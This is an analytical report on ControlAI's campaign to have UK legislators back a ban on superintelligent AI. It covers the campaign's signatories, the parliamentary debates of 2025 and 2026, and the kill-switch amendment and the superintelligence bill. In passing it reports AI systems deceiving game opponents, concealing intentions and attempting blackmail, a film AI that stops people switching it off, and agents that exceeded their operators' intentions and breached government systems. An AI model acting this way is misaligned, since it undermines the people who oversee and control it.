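The third sentence reads, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The signatories make this claim in their own voice, and they say "would" rather than "could". But a system might compromise security and leave nearly everybody alive, for example by crippling power grids or upsetting the military balance between states. The word "extinction" appears only in the first sentence and "superintelligent" only in the third, and no sentence connects them.

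The last sentence calls on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP can sign this without opposing the Labour government, because ministers have already promised the regulation, and an opposition member can sign it as a complaint that they haven't delivered it. The sentence doesn't specify what the rules should be, so the mandatory safety tests that Stowell's committee wanted would satisfy it.

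ControlAI wanted much more than tests. Answering a question on the forum LessWrong, where she posted as leticiagarcia (2025), García Martínez said it sought an independent regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence, and licences for developers and large computing providers. Developers would need a licence to use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in Senator Romney's framework.

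A signatory therefore acknowledges a threat to security, but only cites a warning about extinction. Descriptions of the campaign often blur this distinction. lgonza and a co-author call the text a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", and ControlAI has advertised the support of more than 100 lawmakers for its "campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI". Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and chief executive, described it more accurately in a post as Andrea (2026), which refers to a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. But Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* combines the extinction warning with the threat from superintelligence, which the campaign statement keeps separate. It says that leading researchers and chief executives had repeatedly warned of extinction from superintelligence.

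The careful wording probably helps explain why so many people signed. García Martínez was advised at the outset that legislators would never support such strong language. The text they did support attributes its strongest language to other people.

Many signatories may hold stronger views than the statement they signed. Lord Fairfax, for example, has told the Lords that preventing extinction from AI should be the global priority. The assessment credits ControlAI's briefings with 20 public statements on extinction risk from superintelligence, a better guide than the number of signatures to how many politicians will raise the subject themselves. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that AI companies were pursuing superintelligence "despite acknowledging that it could pose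 an existential threat to humanity". She described success as investment in British AI, guardrails, and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, but did not mention recognition of an extinction risk.

### How many have signed

The number of supporters passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025, according to a ControlAI blog post that California Insider reported. By 5 May 2026 it had reached 125. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, whose members cannot vote on Westminster bills. Together they made up about 9% of the parliamentarians in those bodies.

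| Date | UK signatories | Briefings | Share of those briefed who signed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Not given | More than 70 UK politicians | 1 in 3 | García Martínez |
| December 2025 | More than 100 | Not given | Not given | California Insider |
| January 2026 | More than 110 | More than 200 politicians, in all countries | About 1 in 2 | Andrea |
| May 2026 | 125 | More than 160 UK meetings | 48.5% | lgonza |
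| July 2026 | More than 125 | Not given | Not given | Ahmed |

ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees over the period, and about three of them worked on briefing British politicians.

In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a separate letter that ControlAI published, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter commits its signatories to a particular law, which the campaign statement does not. Some people signed both, including Goldsmith and the Labour MP John McDonnell, so the two totals can't be added together.

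The share who signed covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails. The 48.5% also excludes anyone who already supported the campaign or who signed without being briefed. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different politician who had not yet signed, that rate would give about 78 signatures, well short of 125. The rest must have come by another route, such as email. The share may have risen from a third to a half because the staff got better at briefing, because a longer list of names made signing feel safer, or because ControlAI changed how it counted.

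Accounts also give different dates for the start of the campaign. ControlAI says its briefings began in November 2024, García Martínez says they began in "late 2024", and lgonza and the co-author say the cold outreach began in December. These dates can all be right, since García Martínez first approached politicians with a known interest in AI and turned to cold outreach later.

A difference of a month or two in the start date matters because the assessment ranks ControlAI by speed. By its count, the group gained about 94 signatories a year, and only two of eight other British campaigns matched that pace. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in about a year to support a referendum on leaving the EU. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which sought a climate law, collected 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years, or about 118 a year, although they were signing a parliamentary motion, which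 commits an MP to little. Counting from November 2024 would lower ControlAI's rate to about 83. The ranking depends even more on who counts as a signatory. The totals for the People's Pledge and the Big Ask include only MPs, while ControlAI's also includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited only about 35 MPs a year, well behind both campaigns and about level with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years. However, ControlAI's subject was much less familiar to politicians, which makes its rate more impressive.

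No outsider has audited these results. The assessment is the closest thing to an independent audit, but both its authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, a network that works with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. They disclosed this conflict of interest and said that ControlAI could comment on a draft. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff. They also believed that Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign, but Lord Browne of Ladyton had signed the CAIS statement too.

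Anyone can check the signatories because ControlAI publishes their names. Its page has listed 120 different people, including 32 from the devolved legislatures, the same number as in the assessment. Nobody outside the group can similarly check the number of briefings or the share who signed.

It is harder to tell how many signatories ControlAI persuaded. Its list includes Fairfax, Browne, Lord Ravensdale, Lord Clement-Jones and Viscount Camrose, all of whom had spoken in the Lords debate on advanced AI in July 2023, more than a year before the campaign began. In his post, Andrea Miotti says the coalition led to two Lords debates in January 2026. Fairfax opened the first, but he had already read out the CAIS statement in 2023 and might have sought a debate without the campaign. The briefings may well have made the debates larger or better informed.

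### Shared wording and outside help

Some speakers have themselves disclosed that campaign groups helped them. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, and the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed thanked PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Mohamed is not among the 120 names on ControlAI's page, so such warnings do not reach Parliament only through ControlAI.

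Agreement among legislators from rival parties is much weaker evidence if one organisation briefed them, supplied the statement and offered to help with their amendments than if each of them studied the matter separately. A listener who hears them cite the same experts and make the same request may assume that they reached their views independently. A hundred signatures gathered this way show that a hundred politicians are willing to support the cause, but they add almost nothing to the evidence that AI could cause extinction, because the signatories are relying on the same few scientists and executives.

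ControlAI reuses its wording across countries, sometimes without adapting it. In the German version of its *Campaign Statement*, a sentence about protecting Germans leads into a demand that "Canada should negotiate" an international ban. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records a matching demand in the group's Canadian text. The German page also invites members of the House of Lords to sign.

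The campaign also helps produce some of the public interest it shows politicians. García Martínez used press coverage and opinion polls to persuade them that their constituents cared. She relied most on a poll ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 79% of respondents supported a British AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before release. Andrea Miotti's post lists 18 media publications among the results of the group's work. The poll may still be accurate and the articles fair, but legislators should not take them as signs of concern that arose without the campaign.

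García Martínez's account contains an answer to part of this objection. She described ControlAI's aim as building "common knowledge" of AI risks, the same phrase CAIS had used for its statement. On this view, coordination lets politicians say what they already think, because those who worry about extinction but fear ridicule will speak more readily if colleagues have already signed. She also published the method, including the advice to keep writing to people who don't reply. Shared wording is normal in a joint letter and would mislead people only if the signatories presented the words as their own.

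### Money and lobbying

ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, which gives no figure for his support. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published two of the open letters that legislators cite. A legislator who quotes one of those letters after a ControlAI briefing is therefore drawing on two organisations that share a backer.

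In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said billionaires had funded with $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium.

ControlAI has paid to reach a larger audience than its own videos attract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the videos on its YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million. An episode of *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew another 1.8 million. But if emails from the public account for only five to ten of the signatures, this spending explains few of them. A rich donor's support also doesn't make a warning false, and Hinton and Bengio signed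 theirs well before ControlAI briefed anyone in Parliament.

Miotti responded to the complaint about lobbying by making the same complaint about the industry, telling City AM that AI companies, including "some of the same companies who say AI could destroy humanity", were pressing governments to stall regulation. One of García Martínez's readers on LessWrong found her success worrying, because if fear could sway legislators so easily, lobbyists with more attractive incentives could sway them further. Another reader replied that this would be true only if politicians followed whoever reached them first.

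Several of the people García Martínez briefed, especially MPs and their staff, told her that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

In the government's published records for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. They report that 314 of the technology department's 350 meetings were with industry, which leaves 36 others, but their separate comparison with Google puts that number at 28. Twelve AI organisations also employed outside lobbying firms.

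The authors acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and a meeting about AI may not concern extinction or even regulation. A fairer comparison would count how often each side met the same backbenchers, but MPs do not have to disclose those meetings.

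## What have British MPs and peers said in debate?

MPs and peers held three debates on the dangers of advanced AI in the seven weeks from 10 December 2025, according to Hansard. The MP who opened the first wanted a general law on AI, and the peer who opened the last wanted an international moratorium on superintelligence. A different minister replied to each debate, and none used the word "extinction".

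### Westminster Hall, 10 December 2025

The first debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent member for Dewsbury and Batley, moved a non-binding motion that the House "has considered AI safety". He started with AI's benefits for hospitals and biology, then discussed fraud, job losses and the effect of chatbots on mental health, and finally raised "the potential end of the world" (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025).

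For this last part he quoted Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Bengio thinks humans would be "basically cooked" if they built misaligned machines smarter than themselves, Hinton put the existential threat above 50%, and Russell expects people to lose control on the present course. He then read out the CAIS statement as proof that the risk was real, and told MPs that this was not scaremongering, because "these are professional experts".

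Mohamed also gave evidence of his own. He said that Meta's CICERO, an AI trained to play the board game *Diplomacy*, had formed alliances and broken them when doing so helped it in the game. He also said that researchers testing DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had found that it concealed its intentions. These examples are relevant to one step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, whether a system might mislead the people trying to control it, though deceiving opponents in a game that rewards deceit is very different from killing everyone.

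Mohamed asked for an AI bill with cross-party support, and perhaps a select committee on AI. He cited the EU, California and New York as examples to follow, and praised New York for making companies check automated decisions for bias, though a bias audit would do nothing to stop a superintelligence. Because his request was general, other MPs could easily attach their own concerns to it. Just after he read out the CAIS statement, the Labour MP Julie Minns intervened on his "point about risk" to say that AI might mistranslate British Sign Language.

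Twelve more backbenchers had about three minutes each to speak. Most talked about chatbots, faked images, copyright, fraud or bias against women. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an AI copy of himself that had created more work for him than it saved.

Only Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, asked for a ban on superintelligence. He cited Hinton and Bengio, who had called for one that October. Lake said a ban would work only if the United States and China joined it. He wanted ministers to bring the two countries together, as Britain had at Bletchley Park in 2023, and complained that later summits had put growth ahead of safety.

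Two speakers argued against this approach. One of them, the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley, doubted that anyone could regulate a technology, and compared it to regulating the wheel instead of the car. He said that ChatGPT was a kind of pattern recognition he had learned about at university, now running on far more computing power, and that most of the harms MPs had listed were old ones made quicker and easier. He called general AI "a whole new question" but did not discuss it further. His speech was therefore a good reply to the MPs who had talked about deepfakes, but not to Mohamed or Lake.

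Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, did address the existential risk. He thought it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI, and wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities quickly. This is a serious objection to Lake's remedy, but it treats AI as a weapon that its builders will control, and the experts Mohamed had quoted were warning that they might lose control of it.

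### The head of MI5 as a witness

On 8 January 2026, peers debated a question from Lord Fairfax in Grand Committee, away from the main chamber. He asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", given the warning by the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, about autonomous systems that might evade human control.

Fairfax went on to ask for much more than McCallum had. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and champion an international agreement prohibiting it. He thought there might be only five years left. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI stops people from switching it off. The film was an odd choice, given that McCallum had taken care to say he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

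Other peers cited McCallum more briefly. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, who sits with no party, repeated his view that it would be reckless to ignore the risk. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, took the warning as a sign that the technology was moving faster than anyone had expected, since AGI had been little more than a thought experiment when he first studied AI in 1999. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, spoke of "very real fears, expressed by the head of MI5 no less", though McCallum had described "potential future risks". His position gave the warning weight, but none of the peers offered any evidence from him.

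Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed that advanced AI had become a matter of national security. He accepted the authority of McCallum, the head of MI5, but disagreed with how Fairfax had used his warning, saying it had been about responsibility rather than "panic or science fiction scenarios". McCallum's own words support Leong's reading better than Fairfax's.

On 26 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath questioned Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, about superintelligence. According to the text on Westminster Brief, he quoted McCallum and then cited the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute had written that, in a worst case, unintended behaviour by AI systems could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". This warning is much closer to the extinction argument than anything McCallum said. Lloyd replied that ministers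 took the institute's advice very seriously.

### Company leaders as witnesses

In the debate of 8 January, several peers cited AI companies' own statements as admissions of the risk. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, who cited the three chief executives' signatures on the CAIS statement, also quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, who had told the *Guardian* that people might lose control once AI could improve itself without human help. She then read out OpenAI's view that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it, and that "this requires more technical work".

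The OpenAI quotation may be the most useful of these, because a company gains little by admitting that it doesn't yet know how to make a future product safe. Ritchie also cited a briefing from ControlAI, which had told her that no technical solution was in sight. Despite these warnings, she asked the minister only for an update on regulation.

Baroness Cass, an independent peer, argued that Parliament needed to legislate and that executives should not be the ones deciding whether to teach AI to value human life. She quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had said that the responsibility "shouldn't be left only to companies" and had called for policies to make their work transparent. Clark's remark supports her argument better than a prediction of extinction would have, because he was talking about who should make the decisions. It does not support a ban, and she did not claim that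 it did.

Cass said she could skip some of her quotations because peers had already heard them. The speakers drew on a few sources, and much of the material came from Anthropic. Lord Goldsmith also quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understood perhaps 3% of how AI systems work.

Goldsmith wanted the government to acknowledge the existential risk and support a prohibition on superintelligence until people knew how to control it. He pointed out that the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips, which are made with a small number of lithography machines and installed in huge data centres. He asked who should have access to the chips, and whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

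### Peers with other priorities

Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, began by saying that there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI. She said a growing number of experts, whom she didn't name, thought language models would never reach that level without some form of physical body. Her position resembles Yann LeCun's. If it is right, the shortest timelines in the debate are wrong, although a different kind of AI might still reach human level later.

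Bennett was more worried about AI that people trust too much. That week 45,000 households in Berlin had lost power, some for days. She mentioned this alongside a trial in Northumberland of a flood prediction service, which AI might improve but which would be useless if the electricity or the data failed. She thought people were tempted to regard computers as infallible, though their makers are as fallible as anyone. This danger would exist even if AI never became cleverer than people.

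Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and longtime campaigner for children's online safety, accepted that AI more powerful than its creators was "a fundamental question of our time". But she thought Britain would first lose control in a more ordinary way, because its public services were coming to depend on a few American firms whose systems the state could not inspect or abandon. She cited a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just given to Palantir, an American data company.

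Kidron argued that people would lose control of AI because they had built systems in which nobody was responsible or able to intervene in time, not because AI had suddenly become clever. Researchers who worry about extinction also discuss this, as passive loss of control, so her concern partly overlapped with theirs. She proposed different remedies: auditing systems in Britain, buying from companies that build domestic capability, and keeping the power to refuse. She also said she was joining Fairfax in asking for a stronger AI Security Institute, although he had not asked for one.

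### The Warnock proposal

Harding thought Parliament should settle what it wanted from AI before deciding how to regulate it. She reminded peers of the committee on the ethics of human embryo research, which the philosopher Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984. It proposed that researchers should not keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days, at a time when they could manage only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years, and Harding believed it had settled public opinion as well as the law.

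She said the AI Security Institute was finding out what AI models do, but nobody was asking what they *should* do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to work on that question. People can support such an inquiry however likely they think extinction is.

The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a 14-day limit is easy to check and nobody has a similarly simple test for when an AI system is becoming too powerful. Camrose complained in the same debate that governments, companies and researchers used "AGI" to mean a huge variety of things. An inquiry could try to agree on a definition and a limit, but Warnock's took two years, and Cass thought Britain might have less than the five years that Fairfax allowed.

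Leong didn't reply to the proposal. When Harding repeated it on 26 January, Lloyd said the institute already studied AI's implications for society and its approach was "bearing great fruit". Three days later, Hunt cited Warnock to argue that Britain could lead the world towards a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko wanted a Warnock-style commission instead of a moratorium. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, recalled that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, to no effect.

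### A moratorium, 29 January 2026

Hunt asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he relied heavily on an essay Amodei had published that week. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. His examples included people using AI to make biological weapons that could kill millions or, at worst, destroy all life on earth.

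Most of this concerns people misusing AI, so Hunt added the AI Security Institute's warning about irreversible loss of control. He answered the charge that a moratorium was unrealistic by citing the superpowers' Cold War agreements to reduce nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of the world's nations had ratified. He argued that neither the United States nor China would gain anything from losing control of its own military systems.

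Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, five wanted a moratorium or a prohibition, and the other five either didn't want one or thought it impossible. Lord Strasburger called it "our only hope". Foster supported one too, and asked the government to formally acknowledge extinction risk as a national security priority. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a precedent. The Bishop of Hereford drew on Thomas Aquinas to argue that intelligence without wisdom or love could do great harm. He wanted a moratorium until people could build those virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely.

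Most of the doubters shared the fears behind a moratorium but did not think it was practical. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one "highly desirable" but out of reach while Donald Trump was president. She instead wanted to require researchers to tell the government what they were doing and companies to report and audit their use of AI. Lord Patel, an independent peer, said moratoriums would not work and preferred cooperation with countries such as South Korea that had started to regulate.

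Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He used a Google DeepMind scale that has five levels of general AI, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every human. He said current systems were at the first level, and the government should consult on how to regulate the second, which the next generation of models was likely to reach. He also wanted the government to consider giving the AI Security Institute legal power to test models, because the institute depended on companies' consent. That power would help even if superintelligence never arrives, but it would be far from a guarantee against extinction.

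Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, accepted that knowledgeable people put the risk at about 10%. But he said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they require enormous, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. He argued that whoever built it first would probably win everything, and he thought the result would be worse if the West stopped and North Korea or al-Qaeda did not. He preferred heavy spending on monitoring and kill switches, which Britain could then offer to the world.

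Markham objected to a "one-sided" moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham's point about hiding still matters, because a treaty would be very hard to enforce if a small group could build superintelligence with ordinary equipment. If it needs the chips and huge data centres that Goldsmith described, inspectors would have something to look for. Markham's argument about winning also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, which Hunt feared nobody could do.

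Of those who disagreed, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, went furthest. He hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because curiosity was part of human nature. He was concerned that Ofcom, which regulates online services, was already struggling with its work.

Lloyd did not give Stevenson the confirmation he had asked for, answer Hunt's question or mention a moratorium. She said that AI must remain "secure and controllable" and described the work of the AI Security Institute, including £15 million for research on keeping AI aligned. She closed by arguing that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI.

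### Ministers' replies and the point of use

On 3 December 2025, a week before the Westminster Hall debate, Kanishka Narayan told the House of Commons in a written answer that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". He named loss of control among the risks the AI Security Institute was studying. In the debate, he mentioned neither superintelligence nor loss of control.

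Leong conceded on 8 January that some experts expected AGI by 2030, and that rapid progress could have "transformative impacts on society and national security". Lloyd was more cautious on 26 January, saying that people still disputed what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. But she also called the limits of human control "one of the most pertinent questions" superintelligence raised (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

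On 3 February, Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to Westminster Brief, Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected "over the course of the next couple of years", though he had attributed the forecast to some experts and 2030 was four years away.

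Ministers said that superintelligence was possible, that nobody knew when it might arrive and that people must keep control. They named consequences for the economy, society and security, but never for human survival. Fairfax and Foster had both asked ministers to acknowledge the risk of extinction, but ministers neither confirmed nor denied it. Confirming it would have raised the question of why Britain had no law to address the risk, and a denial would have been hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's own warning.

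When peers and MPs asked about legislation, ministers replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Under this approach, a medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, a financial regulator deals with AI in banks, and data protection and equality laws apply when AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Narayan told Westminster Hall that the point of use was "where the risk relates and tractable action is most feasible". A system that is harmless in a classroom may be dangerous in a hospital, and regulators who know those fields can judge the difference. Leong told the House of Lords on 22 January that sector-specific oversight was better for innovation than a "one-size-fits-all model".

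Clement-Jones interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong said that AI had several layers, such as infrastructure, data and models, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate. He added that, in his personal view, one bill could hardly cover everything. But Labour's manifesto had promised something narrower, which was binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models.

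Ministers said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use, which allowed for this promise because the most powerful models could be the exception. Yet when asked about those models, they kept citing the general rule. A system may escape control in a laboratory before any hospital or bank has used it, so no regulator at the point of use would be responsible for it. Clement-Jones also objected on 29 January that once a system is more intelligent than its regulators, they cannot control how anybody uses it. Lloyd said that the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation.

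Narayan repeated the formula in a written answer to the House of Commons that February. A few months later an MP told him that scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates were warning of existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats", and asked when binding international standards would replace voluntary commitments. Narayan listed the rules that applied at the point of use, new powers over illegal content from chatbots, and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief. The powers over chatbots have very little to do with the risk the MP described. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds then said that even Steve Bannon wanted compulsory vetting of models before release. Narayan replied that conversations about further policy were continuing.

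Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, argued for a single AI law in Grand Committee on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When the House of Lords discussed the subject again on 16 July, a peer complained that the government had a "wait and see" attitude, adding that AI also sees but does not wait. The minister said the government would legislate where it needed to, and cited drug discovery and help for teachers as reasons to treat each use of AI separately. Nobody mentioned extinction that day, but the minister's answer was much the same as in debates that had focused on it, so the warnings had evidently not changed ministers' general position.

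### The second half of 2026

Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported on 22 July that Burnham's new government had disbanded the science and technology department and that peers had used an urgent question to ask what would become of its plans for AI. On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported such cases. He wrote that people's ability to control these systems "must advance with them". A week later the government told Stan that a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach.

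Lake had been due to raise the subject in the Commons on the evening of 26 October, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. He led a debate there on 19 November, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the main chamber's first on regulating advanced AI. MPs had debated AI there in June 2023, so the claim can only be true of advanced AI specifically.

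Before the debate, Lake cited an engineer who had recently left Anthropic and who thought superintelligent AI could pose an existential threat within the decade. The engineer is less eminent than Hinton or Bengio, whom Lake had cited the year before, but Lake could now also point to AI agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. These breaches were real, whereas in January peers had been describing a laboratory experiment in which an AI attempted blackmail. Still, the breaches support a warning about loss of control better than one about extinction. Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and asked the government to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he told the Commons that regulation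 had fallen behind the technology.

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair other committees, and quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* also reports that he said he didn't want to leave the wrong impression, because AI could be "a major force for good".

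Burnham called the moment a "dangerous tipping point" and wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He proposed that developers disclose risks and report incidents, and that independent experts check their work. He hoped to secure an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", at the G20 summit in November 2027, and would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Most of these duties would fall on developers, a considerable change from describing AI as a matter for hospital and bank regulators. But he spoke of "significant harm", and the passages he read out did not mention extinction.

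Later that week, a Times Radio interviewer told Narayan about an AI expert kept awake by the possibility of human extinction, and asked whether he agreed with her. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He went further than any minister had in the previous twelve months of debates, although he was speaking outside Parliament. He said he was also worried about a "chronic risk" that Britain would depend on foreign technology companies. Kidron had given a similar warning in January.

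## What became of the British proposals to ban superintelligence?

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the party never promised to ban superintelligence. Two weeks later, ministers set out their plans for the parliamentary session in the King's Speech. They now intended only to seek appropriate legislation for those companies, and their list of planned laws included no AI bill.

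Legal commentators had expected a bill to follow, but they wrote in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* that it had still not appeared in the autumn of 2026 and that there was no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. When peers asked about AI legislation that July, the minister named a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief, and presented it as a way to seize AI's opportunities. The manifesto had promised to constrain the companies building the strongest models.

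The government had no AI bill for MPs to amend, so those who wanted limits on advanced AI could add them to a bill on another subject or write their own bill. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tried both in 2026.

### The kill switch

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under British cyber regulation for the first time. It would cover centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment that soon became known as the "kill switch". More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

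MPs debated the bill on 16 June, and Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the amendment in full. It would have let ministers make regulations allowing the government to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, as a last resort. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Somebody or something had compromised an important computer network.
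- An AI system had caused this or contributed to it.
- The result was likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and rehearse for emergencies. A minister who used the power would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

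The amendment applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. On a strict reading, it would not have covered an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory, although loss of control could easily begin there.

The amendment mentions "superintelligent AI" once, in a list of subjects for a government report due every six months. The list includes AI systems that can compromise national security by themselves, escape human oversight and upend international stability, with superintelligent AI as one example. ControlAI overstated the text when it claimed that the amendment defined superintelligence and might be the first law to do so.

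The amendment seems to have failed in the Commons, because that summer Sobel was encouraging the House of Lords to take it forward. Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a kill switch in the Lords. Mondaq reports that the Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing AI.

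This reply is right about systems that run abroad, which a British minister could not switch off. But it doesn't explain why a minister should lack the power to stop an attack from a data centre in Britain. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported a different complaint from industry, that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

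Other peers also proposed changes to the same bill. Lord Tarassenko, who had asked in January for the AI Security Institute to have legal powers, tabled three amendments on the subject, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government opposed.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, described in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It was meant to help ministers understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules were to follow after consultation. It is unclear whether peers voted on the kill switch.

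### What the bill would prohibit

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, the day after ControlAI published its full draft of the bill. That draft differs by at least one word from the version lawyers later quoted, so the official text may differ from it elsewhere too.

The draft classes an AI system as superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike Nick Bostrom's definition, the draft's doesn't require the system to be cleverer than people at most tasks. The draft doesn't contain the word "extinction", but the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in the US that month also covers systems able to bring about "the destruction or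 disempowerment of humanity", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, to help anyone else do so, or to deploy or operate one. Developers could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence.

A ban that took effect only once somebody had built a superintelligence would come too late, so much of the draft deals with what it calls precursors:

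- **Resources** are the inputs that developers need, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would record who their customers were, how much they used and for what purpose. Any supplier who suspected a crime would have to report it.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. They count only if the system can exercise them without meaningful human direction.
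- **Accelerants** are goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one named is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing and training other AI systems without a person approving each stage.

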